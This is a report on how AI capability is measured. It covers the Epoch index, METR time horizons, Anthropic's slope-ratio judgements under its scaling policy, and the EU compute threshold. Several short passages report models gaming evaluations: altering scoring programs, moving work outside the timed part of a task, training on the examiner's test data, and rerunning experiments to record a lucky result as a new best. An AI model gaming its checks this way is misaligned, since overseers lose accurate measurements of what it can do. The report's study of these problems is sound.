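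The index's trend depends heavily on the assumption. If each point above 150 represented about two-thirds as much real improvement as a point below it, progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been as fast as progress from GPT-5 to Astra, and the models would still rank in the same order.

Lewis suggests that something like this may explain the 2024 acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. Reasoning models are strongest in these areas, so the new benchmarks may have tilted the index in their favour. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. METR's time horizon shows a similar acceleration, but he thinks a similar flaw may have produced it, in which case the two measures do not confirm each other. He also sees WeirdML's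 steady trend as consistent with his explanation, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope.

This account is plausible but unproven, as Lewis himself says. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, and the index may have corrected for that properly. Most of the scores also come from recent models, so the slopes of older and easier benchmarks are harder to estimate. WeirdML doesn't settle the question, because Epoch's explanation for its steady trend fits the same data.

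Epoch can reply that one simple curve describes many benchmarks fairly well. Anyone who wants to stretch or shrink part of the scale has to explain why the curves of different benchmarks should all bend at the same level of capability. This is a reason to prefer the logistic scale for describing benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. Lewis also argues that even a perfect scale would measure only a model's tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly. The Bayesian revision doesn't resolve this. In mid-November 2026, three months after Lewis's essay, Epoch AI still described the scale as linear.

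The objection matters more for oversight rules that depend on the intervals between scores, such as one that responds to a doubling in the rate of progress, than for rules that depend only on order. A rule that requires new tests whenever a model exceeds the highest score so far would work on any scale that ranks models correctly. The objection does affect Anthropic, which tracks the slope of its own version of the index. Its evaluators could check whether an apparent acceleration still appears when they use a different curve, or when they score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. The second check would leave them with fewer scores, however, and Lewis warns that sparse data could hide a real acceleration.

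## METR's task-completion time horizon

METR expresses a model's capability in human working time, a more familiar unit than a point on the Epoch index, which takes its scale from benchmark scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly because many developers had promised to base their safeguards on what their models could do.

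### From human timings to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script (a file of commands). Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data files takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

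METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

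Next, the model attempts every task in a harness that lets it run code and use other tools. Kwa and colleagues ran each task about eight times, and METR now runs it six times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, an attempt succeeds when it reaches a level set to represent human performance.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

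Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. METR fits *h*, the 50% horizon, and *β*, which determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten to twenty. The curve has the same shape as in item response theory, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take, not on the models' results.

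The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes current figures, explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition does not make a task longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

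### An example from 2025

In December 2025 METR published time horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports them as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures are out of date because METR has since enlarged its task set and corrected a mistake in its fitting. Newer models also have much longer horizons.

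The two figures are enough to calculate the whole curve. At 80 per cent success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes and the 80% horizon is 27 minutes, which makes ln 289 − ln 27 equal to 2.371. Dividing 1.386 by 2.371 gives a slope, *β*, of about 0.585, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. For an eight-hour task, *β*(ln 289 − ln 480) is −0.297, which gives a 43 per cent chance of success. The table gives the results for other lengths.

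| Time a person needs | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Taken literally, the top row means that Opus 4.5 was 99% reliable only on tasks about as hard as recognising a shell script. METR has good reasons for not publishing 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

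The curve may also have the wrong shape at that end. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones, which a smooth curve cannot reproduce. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. In that range, a slight change in a model's ability can change its horizon a lot, so even the 27-minute figure is less certain than it appears.

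An operator considering unsupervised work should start from the 80% horizon, though even that allows many failures. Suppose Opus 4.5 had to do ten half-hour tasks in a row, each relying on the one before. If it had an 80% chance of success on each task and failures were independent, it would complete all ten only about one time in nine.

Some tasks suit a model better than others of the same length, so its failures are not really independent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could check that work less, but the horizon doesn't identify those tasks.

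### The trend

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled almost as fast.

Progress since 2024 has been faster, but the exact pace depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). At 109 days, the time horizon grows about 10-fold in a year; at 89, it grows about 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A change in the test could therefore trigger a rule that responds to the speed of progress.

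Equal doublings of the time horizon may not be equal gains in capability, an objection Lewis also raised against the Epoch index. Fithian concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. Most of that rise fell in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so it may overstate the improvement between the two models. The later rise to about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, fell in a range where Fithian found the relationship between task length and difficulty close to METR's assumption.

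### Errors in the human times

Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and 21 tasks had no human timing. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers.

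*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much this matters. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were off by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 12 hours might be 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

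This agrees with METR's position that the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the harder tasks would look too short relative to the easier ones, which could change the doubling time.

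Other critics object to the width of the confidence intervals. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. The overlap is weaker evidence against the test than it appears, because both models attempted the same tasks. An unusually hard selection of tasks would lower both horizons and could leave their order unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizon estimates were highly correlated between models for this reason. The width still matters to an overseer who wants to set a capability threshold at, say, 10 hours.

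### The sixteen-hour limit

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and by 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less. The longest took about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

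Saturation on ordinary benchmarks produces scores near 100 per cent, whereas on METR's measure it produces an interval around the time horizon with almost no upper limit. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement that followed, despite METR's caution about noise. A lower bound like this can justify adding safeguards but not omitting them, because it puts no upper limit on what the model can do.

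Longer tasks would raise the limit, but METR has to find out how long people take to complete them. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR had already relied heavily on estimates in the January expansion, which had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Estimating the rest was cheaper, but it means the newest models are measured largely against guesses about how long people take.

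### Scoring a model that cheats

Some models pass tasks without doing them, for example by altering the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

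Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly and simply found a quicker route. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the run avoids both problems, but the remaining tasks may be those where cheating was hard, which may not be typical of the full set. The two higher figures are also far beyond the longest tasks in the set, so they depend on extrapolating the curve.

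A model that cheats on a test by exploiting the marking program may also exploit automatic checks on its work when deployed, whether its true horizon is 11 hours or 70. Its operator then needs checks that the model cannot influence, and people to read some of its work.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, which makes them fair to someone new to the work. Witkin calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, none involves other people or AI agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes.

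Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. This supports the trend within METR's collection but doesn't show that it holds for work much messier than anything in the set.

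Familiarity with the work also makes a large difference. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of work for someone who knew the project. METR therefore compares a model to a new employee or freelancer, and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work.

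Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed its research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore probably less than three hours, whereas METR had estimated 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview in the spring. The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

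Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 9 minutes for Google and, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous requests, 16 minutes for OpenAI. He compares these with horizons inferred from the Epoch index, where a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The inferred horizons are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

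The comparison shows how misleading a benchmark horizon can be as a forecast of useful work. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because its long horizons are extrapolations for models that METR's tasks could not measure. The two scales are also based on different people. OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers' work, much of which takes an outsider far longer, and the gap between contractors and maintainers could explain a good part of the discrepancy. Naam accepts that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold, but his figures are well above that.

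The right measure for oversight depends on the harm in question. An AI agent doing research inside a company has to deal with undocumented code and vague requests, so OpenAI's figures are the better guide to how much it can speed up research. An attacker can often choose a well-defined target and find out immediately whether an attempt worked. METR's tidy tasks may resemble such attacks more closely, so a low success rate in office work would be a poor reason to relax security.

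METR measures the time horizon mostly on software tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths were very different, and some of the data were less reliable than in the original study. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 16-hour horizon in software cannot be used as the figure for laboratory biology or persuasion.

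### The November 2026 update

METR's latest work tries to measure longer and less tidy tasks directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results for public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. It concludes that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs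 useful. In another they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results partly address the complaint about tidiness, since METR has now tested work that no program can grade. Like Epoch AI's point about easily checked answers, they are also a reason not to extend the exponential trend to all research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said researchers still had much more to do.

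Open-ended tasks create measurement problems that paying for longer timings won't fix. METR's staff have to judge the answers themselves, which is slower than running a marking program, and experts may disagree about what is useful. None of the models' evaluation designs was useful, so METR can't measure how fast models are improving at designing evaluations until some designs are good enough or it finds a way to give credit for partial success.

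Outsiders can retest public models, but they can't recheck the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.

### Evidence of what a model cannot do

A short horizon is only indirect evidence that a model cannot do something. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes makes it unlikely that the model could carry out a research project lasting weeks, but it might still find a quicker way to make a valuable discovery. METR has since tested this more directly.

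The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per attempt to make it faster. METR then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the model would achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than the person only below that budget.

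Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.1 made real progress. Careful checking showed that GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, respectively. METR estimated that a 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. The expenditure horizons of the six models ranged from zero to $3,300.

The speedrun and the time horizon have different weaknesses, so together they make a better case about GPT-5 than either does alone. The speedrun is a real project with a goal that people have pursued for two years, and METR's time-horizon tasks cover a much wider range of work. Both suggest that GPT-5 could not have automated a substantial part of AI research with the harnesses and budgets METR used, assuming it was not deliberately underperforming. The speedrun's narrow subject and METR's very uncertain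 estimate of the cost of the human work still limit the case. It also applies only to GPT-5, and a developer could not have relied on it for two later models that passed the point at which GPT-5 had failed.

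## Anthropic's use of a capability trend in release decisions

With each major release, Anthropic has to judge whether its new model could speed up AI research. It publishes the judgement in a system card, a document that describes a model's test results and safeguards. Since spring 2026, it has used the slope of its version of the Epoch index as part of the evidence.

### The threshold for automated research

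The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a capability threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of research. By "dramatically" it means a sustained doubling of the pace, or roughly two years of progress in one.

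The threshold is meant to give early warning of a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore counts only acceleration that comes from AI, since doubling the pace by hiring people or buying chips would not start such a loop. Anthropic also does not count a doubling of each researcher's output as a doubling of progress. It expects diminishing returns to research effort, so output would have to much more than double for the pace of progress to double.

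Anthropic could still release a model that crossed the threshold if it decided that its existing safeguards kept the risk low. It judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold but restricted access to the model because of its skill at hacking.

### From an index to a slope ratio

Anthropic calls its version of the index the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The index applies Epoch's statistical method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets of scores is weak, and AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

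To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic plots its models by date, using the best-scoring settings for each, and leaves out any model that did not improve on the earlier ones. It then chooses one of the remaining models as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and compares their slopes:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

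A ratio of 1 means that the pace hasn't changed, and 2 means that it has doubled. Anthropic repeats the calculation with each of the three models before the newest one as the breakpoint. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a company's best models have improved by 12 points a year, or one point a month. A new model arrives two months after its predecessor and scores 6 points higher, where the old pace would have added 2. If the predecessor is the breakpoint, the later slope is 6 points in two months, or 36 a year, and the ratio is 3. If the breakpoint is a model released four months before the predecessor, the later slope is 10 points in six months, or 20 a year, and the ratio is 1.7. The table also shows the results if the new model had scored 3 points lower or higher. Each later slope runs straight from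 the breakpoint to the new model.

| New model's lead over its predecessor | Ratio with breakpoint two months back | Ratio with breakpoint six months back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 points | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 points | 4.5 | 2.2 |

An error of 3 points is quite possible. Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for a later model, Mythos 5, extends about 4 points in each direction. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

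One new point also isn't enough to tell whether the pace has changed lastingly or progress has jumped once. If progress in the example returned to 12 points per year after the new model, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.3 within a year. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

Anthropic tested the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and describes it as relatively stable under these removals. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had seemed to break the trend when it came out. However, it concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes in data and method, and it was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. The evidence for some upward bend is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio. Even the bend depends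 on Epoch's assumption that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains, which Lewis disputes.

### The models after Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 matched the trend from before Mythos Preview. Neither was as capable as Mythos Preview, so neither counted toward the slope ratio. Their scores were weak evidence that progress had returned to its old pace, because a company's best models can improve faster while a less capable line stays on its old trend.

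Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (interval 157.3 to 165.4) and Opus 5 scored 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3). Opus 5's score was the highest Anthropic had measured, but Anthropic considered the two models statistically indistinguishable and left Opus 5 out of the ratio. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not see this as a sign of further acceleration, though it said the evidence was not conclusive.

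The comparison could hardly have revealed any acceleration, because the two releases were about six weeks apart. Even if scores on Epoch's index rose at twice their recent pace, a company's best score would increase by only about 3.5 points in that time, less than the margin of error on either model's score.

From Mythos 5 onwards, Anthropic has released its strongest model as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, for approved users. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and on the "expected trendline of improvement". In September, Anthropic similarly judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the new model's ability to accelerate research was in line with current trends. Neither statement shows that the pace was normal, because a model can be on trend when the trend itself has become steeper.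 A lasting acceleration would consist of several such models in a row.

Anthropic's later estimates came closer to a doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. On 9 November, Anthropic announced another pair of models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which it also judged to be below the threshold.

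### Separating AI's contribution

The index measures how capable each model is, but not how Anthropic made it. More computing power, more staff, a researcher's new idea or help from AI could each raise the slope by the same amount. Isolating AI's share would require estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help, and benchmark scores contain no information about that.

Anthropic considers the index more useful for ruling out acceleration, arguing that if overall progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. This holds only if nothing else is slowing progress down. If new ideas became harder to find while AI made researchers more productive, the two effects could cancel out and leave the slope unchanged. The feedback loop might then be starting without showing up in the index.

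Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress in the period before Mythos Preview. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the advances, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic considered the details of these advances too sensitive to publish, but it told external reviewers more about them.

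It also pointed out that any AI assistance behind Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. This is correct, but it makes the index a poor guide to whether to release a particular model, because Mythos Preview's effect on research can appear only in its successors' scores, after Anthropic's staff have used it for months.

Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own and found them overstated. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic admits that following up only positive claims introduces some bias, because doing so cannot reveal contributions that people overlooked.

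The remaining argument uses technical staff's estimates of how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean was about 4 times. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity uplift about ten times as large.

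If progress depends on productivity through a constant elasticity *ε*, then

pace multiplier = *u*^*ε*

where *u* is the productivity uplift. Anthropic's estimate that an uplift of about 40 would double the pace implies an *ε* of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2. An uplift of 4 would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. This result depends on people's ability to judge how productive they would be without AI, which they have little chance to check.

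### Research tasks and staff experience

Anthropic used to have a simpler test, a set of automated research tasks that it considered easier than accelerating AI research, so a model that failed them was probably below the threshold. The table shows recent results on some of these tasks, along with the score that Anthropic considers equivalent to a given number of hours of human effort.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Human-effort threshold |
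|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 399× | 431× | 449× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecast a time series (error; lower is better) | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up language-model training | 52× | 70× | 69× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Train a four-legged robot (score) | 30.9 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 77.2% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% (40 hours) |

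Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat the best human performance on all but two of the tasks in the full set. Anthropic still publishes the results for comparison but no longer relies on them. Near-perfect results remove one reason to believe a model can't run a research programme, but these tasks, like METR's, are tidier than most research. Anthropic has added a harder version of the language-model training task, which starts from code that is already well optimised. Opus 5 sped this code up 14-fold, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5.

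Some of the attempts also involved cheating. In one task, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the examiner's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check the best scores.

Because the tasks are saturated, Anthropic relies mainly on its experience of using its models. Staff worked with Mythos Preview every day, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer reached this judgement by talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic thinks the judgement is well informed but concedes that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". The company was also less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

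Anthropic did publish some of this evidence. In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness. The sample is small, and the question only partly matches the threshold, because AI could double the pace of research by doing enough of everyone's work without being able to replace any single employee.

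Anthropic also described some typical failures. In one, a user kept finding factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking it to check its work. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on unchanged code, to try to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one as a new best. These examples support the claim that the model lacked a good researcher's judgement, but they don't show how much it sped up the people who corrected it.

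External testers found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that finding and implementing those four would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers had severely limited its time, so it might have done better under normal conditions.

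Anthropic measures research acceleration internally by combining productivity estimates with data on how much staff use AI and how much of their output involves it. It publishes few of these measures, for competitive reasons. In July, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement, and that the total effect was less than a sustained doubling. It added that staff had not adopted Opus 5 in the way it would expect if the model were a large practical advance on Mythos 5.

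### METR's reviews

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risks from all its models together. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and people's difficulty in giving well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including the survey itself and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

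In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's earlier tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's assessments. The later review drew on much more of Anthropic's internal data, which may explain why it was less reassuring.

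METR published the review alongside an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From August to October, a small team examined computing power, staffing, surveys and scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

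METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the ratio, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's claim that people were responsible for the gains behind Mythos Preview.

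Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. Like those behind Epoch's trend, the benchmarks are weighted towards work that is easy to check.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the figure as very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Under the constant-elasticity formula, a 12-fold uplift would make progress about 1.6 times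 as fast. This is close to METR's figure for AI's contribution, but the match may be a coincidence because both numbers are so uncertain.

METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders who track only released models will therefore notice an acceleration late. Since a company can use a model for research without selling it, assessments made only at release could miss the model that starts a feedback loop.

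### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Four days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and maintained that both models were below that threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to this decision, although he accepted Anthropic's conclusions about biological weapons. He complained more generally that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes".

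The disagreement is partly about how to read the policy. If the policy requires the overall pace to double, with AI as a likely reason, METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold. If it requires AI's contribution to double the pace on its own, an estimate of about 1.7 is further below. METR's figures are uncertain enough that the true value could be clearly above or clearly below the threshold. Anthropic can therefore defend its conclusion, but an early-warning threshold is of little use if it requires proof that the acceleration has already happened.

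Outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating METR's work, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

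This is a reasonable defence of keeping research methods secret, but not of leaving the rule unclear. Anthropic could say how much of the acceleration must come from AI, how long it must last and which breakpoint it will use, without revealing how it trains its models. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

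## Training compute as an early indicator in EU law

A regulator could hardly examine every developer as closely as METR examined Anthropic. Tests based on conversations, puzzles or software tasks also require a working model. By the time one exists, the developer has spent the money to train it, wants to release it and may already be using it internally. A regulator that wants evaluators ready in time, or good security around the weights from the start, needs an indicator that is available before training begins.

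The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as an early indicator of the model's capability. According to Recital 112 of the Act, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will exceed a given compute threshold.

### Counting the operations

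A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Each prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6*ND*

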